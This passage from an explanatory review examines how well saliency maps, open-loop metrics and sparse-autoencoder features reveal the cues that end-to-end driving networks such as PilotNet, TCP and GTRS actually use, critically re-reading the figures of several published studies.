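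The original remedy relies on intervention. De Haan and colleagues described each scene by n factors and trained one network to act with any subset of them hidden, which covers 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They then tried different subsets and kept the one that earned the highest reward. In the hill and hopping robot tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it identified the ball and paddles as causes and the number as irrelevant.

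The method needs factors that each describe one thing. When the team mixed the three factors of the hill task, the reward fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 in a version that asked the expert for help instead. Pixels are mixed too, since one pixel's brightness may depend on the paint, the weather and the car's position. Hiding pixels one at a time is therefore a poor way to search for the causes of good steering. The team tested the method only on the simulated tasks, not on driving.

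### What an accurate map would reveal

Maps are good at exposing cues that a controller obviously should not use. For the network that brakes when the light is on, an accurate map would highlight the dashboard, and an engineer would see at once that something was wrong.

Reconstructions are much less useful when the misleading cue is part of a sensible object. In the motorway example, the vehicle ahead is a reasonable thing to highlight, because a driver has to avoid hitting it. The fault lies in how the network uses the vehicle, and a map of highlighted pixels doesn't show that.

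A map also shows where a cue is, but not which property of the object matters. NVIDIA's 2019 networks steered partly by distortions that the company's software had put into the images. An accurate map of such a network might highlight poles, parked cars and lane markings. An engineer would probably conclude that the network was using the positions of those objects, when it was using how the software had bent them.

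Sometimes the real cause of a driver's action is not in the image. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the brake-light example as a hidden common cause, which leads the driver to brake and so turns on the light. If the hazard is outside the camera's view, or the driver reacts to a siren, the network can learn only from whatever tends to accompany the braking. In those cases, even an accurate map of the image could not highlight what made the driver brake.

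### Cues that are not in the current image

PilotNet steers from single frames. Tampuu and colleagues point out that a single camera image doesn't directly show how fast the car or anything else is moving. Many later networks therefore take in several frames, keep a memory of earlier ones or receive the measured speed as a separate input. A map of the current image doesn't show how any of these affected the steering.

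The inputs that a reconstruction leaves out can account for most of a controller's output. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Li and others about nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. A small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration predicted the recorded paths as accurately as the best planners. A planner with cameras could learn the same shortcut, and a reconstruction would still highlight parts of its images.

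An invented steering network shows how misleading this can be. At each frame it computes

sₜ = 0.9 × sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × g(image)

where sₜ₋₁ is the previous command and g(image) is always the correct command for the present frame. Suppose a driver enters a bend and increases 1/r by 0.001 per frame for ten frames, from 0 to 0.010. On the recording, the network receives the driver's previous command each time, so its tenth output is

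0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.0091

This is close to the correct 0.010. If the network receives its own previous command instead, its tenth output is only 0.0041, a turn with a radius of about 240 metres instead of 100. (The calculation ignores how the images would change as the car ran wide.)

The map would look the same in both cases, with the lane lines at full brightness, because scaling a map hides how much of the output came from the image. To catch this, an engineer would have to measure how much the previous command and the speed affect the output, for example by changing each while keeping the image fixed, and report the results alongside the map.

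### Recorded images and real driving

The tests of highlighted pixels in the previous section mostly used recorded images. Open-loop evaluation also uses recorded images, comparing the network's output with the driver's recorded command without letting the network control the car. In closed loop, the network's commands affect which images it receives next, so it can encounter unfamiliar views, a problem called distribution shift.

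The network may use different cues when the car has drifted out of position. Suppose the maps for a set of recordings mostly highlight the left lane line. If the car drifts far enough to the left, that line leaves the picture, and the network has to use something else to steer back. Maps of the recordings don't show what it will use. PilotNet's training included images warped to imitate such drifts, so an engineer could compute maps for those, but the warping adds its own distortions. Frames from the network's own drives would be better, especially from the seconds before a safety driver took over.

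Good open-loop accuracy is not a reliable sign of good driving either. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the data, the design and the training procedure. They then compared each network's error on recorded driving with its success in 25 trips through a town that it had not seen in training. Among the half of the results with the lowest error, the strength of the correlation between squared error and success depended on the recordings:

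| Recordings used to measure the error | Correlation with success (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| Central camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Central camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Three cameras | 0.77 |

The correlation rose when the recordings included views away from the expert's path. The individual results also show that the error can be a poor guide to driving success. Three networks with errors of 0.0065 or 0.0066 in the new town completed 4%, 36% and 56% of their trips. Each made only 25 trips, so the gap between 36% and 56% could be chance, but the gap between 4% and 56% is far too large for that.

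Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar average errors. One completed most trips, and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Its worst mistakes were brief, so they hardly affected its average error. Maps from typical frames could also miss such mistakes, so an engineer should include frames from turns and near-failures as well as a random sample.

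More recently, Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven planners that predict a path and found no significant correlation between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14. With only seven planners, even a moderate correlation could go undetected. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

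The correlation was much stronger, 0.90 across eight planners, for the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a recorded scene for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress. But SafeDrive, a very cautious planner, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop tests, which penalize slow driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) also found open-loop error partly informative when the scenes were difficult and varied. The planner with the largest error drove worst, but the most accurate one, VAD, did not drive best.

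Wrong cues explain only part of this gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists other reasons: open-loop measures often penalise safe alternatives to what the driver did, other road users don't react to the planner, and closed-loop results depend on the simulator and the software that turns a path into commands. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that predicted paths could be close to the recorded one and still contain physically implausible jumps, mostly in the middle. Smoothing the paths improved driving enough to win a closed-loop competition. A planner can thus use the right pixels and still drive badly for reasons that a map would not show.

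### Does a map that makes sense deserve trust?

Bojarski and colleagues (2017) intended their PilotNet masks to help improve the system and to create trust that it was using the essential cues for safe steering. They concluded that PilotNet learns features that "make sense" to a human and ignores structures irrelevant to driving.

The network was trained without lane-marking labels, so a picture that highlights lane markings could be a sign that it learned to detect them on its own. But lane lines are among the strongest edges in almost any road image, so a method that only traced edges would often produce an equally sensible picture, whatever the network was doing.

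How much a sensible map should count depends on how likely it would be if the network did not use the highlighted cues. Suppose an engineer begins by thinking it equally likely that a map shows what a good network uses and that it shows edges regardless. The following probabilities are invented:

| Frame and result | Probability if the map shows a good network's cues | Probability if it only shows edges | Engineer's belief in the first explanation afterwards |
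|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh lane lines, highlighted | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Lane lines highlighted, strong tar seams left out | 80% | 10% | 89% |

The engineer learns little from the picture of the empty road with fresh paint, but a great deal from the one where the mask omits tar seams, because an edge tracer would rarely leave them out. By this standard, NVIDIA's best example is the mask that left out a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. The team also checked the masks with the pixel-shift experiment. Such checks matter because regions that looked plausible often failed Kim and Canny's causal filtering.

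Even the second row doesn't cover situations where the network's cues might mislead it. The motorway network with w = 0.5 would produce sensible maps on every ordinary frame. A sensible-looking map may also do some harm if it leads an engineer to stop looking for faults. A strange map is more useful for NVIDIA's first aim because it gives the engineer something to investigate, even if the fault turns out to be in the mapping method.

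### Maps, steering and traffic violations

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) asked whether a network with more interpretable feature maps also drives better. They started from TCP, a network that steers from a single front camera, and added a training term that rewards different feature maps for being active in different parts of the image. They tested TCP and the modified version, DTCP, in closed loop in CARLA, with five runs each.

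| | TCP | DTCP |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Route completed | 88.4% | 98.4% |
| Red-light violations per km | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The new version drove better overall. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute its worse record at stop signs to its higher speed, since the slower TCP more often happened to meet the simulator's requirement for a stop.

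They also compared maps of the last layer of the image encoder with the positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In the four towns they report, TCP's highlighting covered 6% to 9% of the area of these objects, and DTCP's covered 27% to 33%. For both, however, only 1% or 2% of the highlighting fell on the objects. These averages suggest that DTCP's maps covered more of the objects largely because they highlighted a larger area, not because they were more selective.

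Their most direct comparison with steering used the correlation between the total amount of highlighting and the steering signal:

| Steering signal | TCP | DTCP |
|---|---|---|
| From the control branch | −0.223 | +0.122 |
| From the planned path | −0.060 | +0.186 |

The positive sign of the correlations can't show that DTCP attends to cues relevant to driving, although Mirzaie and Rosenhahn took it as evidence of this. TCP's steering values run from −1 to 1, so unless the comparison used absolute values, a positive correlation means only that the highlighting increases as the steering moves towards one side. The correlations are also weak. Their squares, which give the share of variation the two quantities have in common, are at most 5%. For the control branch, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn write that DTCP explained three times as much variation as TCP, but the ratio in their table is 0.30, which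 means that DTCP explained less.

The study supplements pixel maps with a closed-loop measure of driving. Because it changed the training by adding the new term, its results are reasonable evidence that the term improves driving. However, repeating the test five times doesn't show how much the result would vary if the networks were trained again. The study did not change the highlighted pixels, so the link between clearer maps and fewer violations is a correlation, and the training term could have improved both independently.

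### Maps before and after a change of country

*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* compared saliency maps of PilotNet before and after adaptation to Australian highways. The researchers trained one version of the network on American data as recorded and another on the same data mirrored left to right. They tested each version before and after fine-tuning it on 30,000 frames from about five hours of Australian driving. For each version, they averaged Integrated Gradients maps over a random set of test images and measured how much of the highlighting lay to the left of the lane, within it and to the right.

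| Training | Squared error | Correlation with driver | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | −0.18 | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Mirrored American | 930.03 | −0.47 | 75.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 0.22 | 41.2% | 48.5% | 10.3% |
| Mirrored, then Australian | 3.51 | 0.44 | 53.4% | 27.0% | 19.2% |

The paper treats attention to the left as a sign of successful adaptation. The last two rows fit that idea, but the second row doesn't. Its network had by far the most highlighting on the left but also the largest error, about 30 degrees on a typical frame, and it tended to steer the opposite way from the driver. The much larger ResNet showed the same pattern after training on mirrored data alone, with 65% of its highlighting on the left and a squared error of 824.

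The researchers blame mirrored road signs and other features that look wrong when reversed. Another possible cause is that a steering value was not negated when its image was mirrored, even though a mirrored left turn is a right turn. A network could then respond to the right part of the image but steer the wrong way. The percentages would not reveal this error because they measure where the highlighted pixels are, not which way those pixels make the car turn.

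Human expectations also shaped the measurement. All four versions highlighted parts of the background, and the researchers limited part of their analysis to the road to exclude sky, trees and surrounding objects. This helps compare the sides of the road but removes any evidence that the network uses background cues it shouldn't.

The study's averages show more clearly than a single-frame map what changes when a network adapts. But the study varied only the training, used only recorded images and never removed a highlighted region to see whether the steering changed. Its results show that the maps and errors both changed with training, but not that the shift to the left improved the steering.

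### Looking for concepts inside a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, looked at a planner's internal features with a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of network as in the earlier study of braking. If x is the list of activations, an encoder E turns it into feature values z = E(x), and a matrix D turns those back into an approximation of x. Training minimises

‖x − D E(x)‖²

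while keeping only the k largest values in z. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, which single units in a network often don't.

They applied this to GTRS, a planner that scores many possible paths and has separate outputs for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. The autoencoder had 256 features, of which up to 64 could be active at once. They named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most. A feature may also respond to other things, so the names carry the same risk as Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of top activations.

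In one scene, the planner chose a path straight ahead, and a strongly active feature for yellow markings at left turns counted against that path. An activation map would highlight the markings but would not show that they were evidence for a different path.

Next, Motzkus and Bernhard set individual features to their average values and measured the change in each output. Features for a vehicle ahead affected all of the outputs, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The researchers think the planner learned this because a close vehicle ahead often means that there is a junction or traffic light nearby. They measured the effect by intervening, but inferred the explanation from what tends to occur together in the data. Scenes with a vehicle ahead and no traffic light would test that explanation. A pixel map can hide this kind of fault, because a highlighted vehicle looks reasonable even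 when it affects the traffic-light output.

They also traced features back to the camera images and warned that the resulting maps can be misleading. A feature may represent weather or lighting, which has no particular location, or may depend on the car's speed instead of the image. In GTRS, the strides of the convolutional layers also caused strong highlighting in the middle of the image that could hide the real signal. Removing an input was more informative in one case, where taking away the rear camera of another planner, iPAD, did not change its features.

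Finally, they set three features that seemed to have a harmful influence to zero and scored the planner on NAVSIM again:

| Measure | Features active | Features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the change did more than repair the damage from inserting the autoencoder. This is the only one of the three studies that changed the features a network uses and measured the effect on its decisions. It is good evidence that the three features affected the planner's choices, but weaker evidence that they represented mistaken concepts, because removing them may only have made the planner more cautious.

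The gain may not carry over to closed-loop driving either. NAVSIM replays other vehicles' recorded movements, so they don't react to the planner. Wang and colleagues also found that progress, the one measure that got worse, was the best single predictor of closed-loop scores. Testing the altered planner in a simulator with reactive traffic would show whether it drives better, and removing three randomly chosen features instead would show whether the gain depends on which features are removed.
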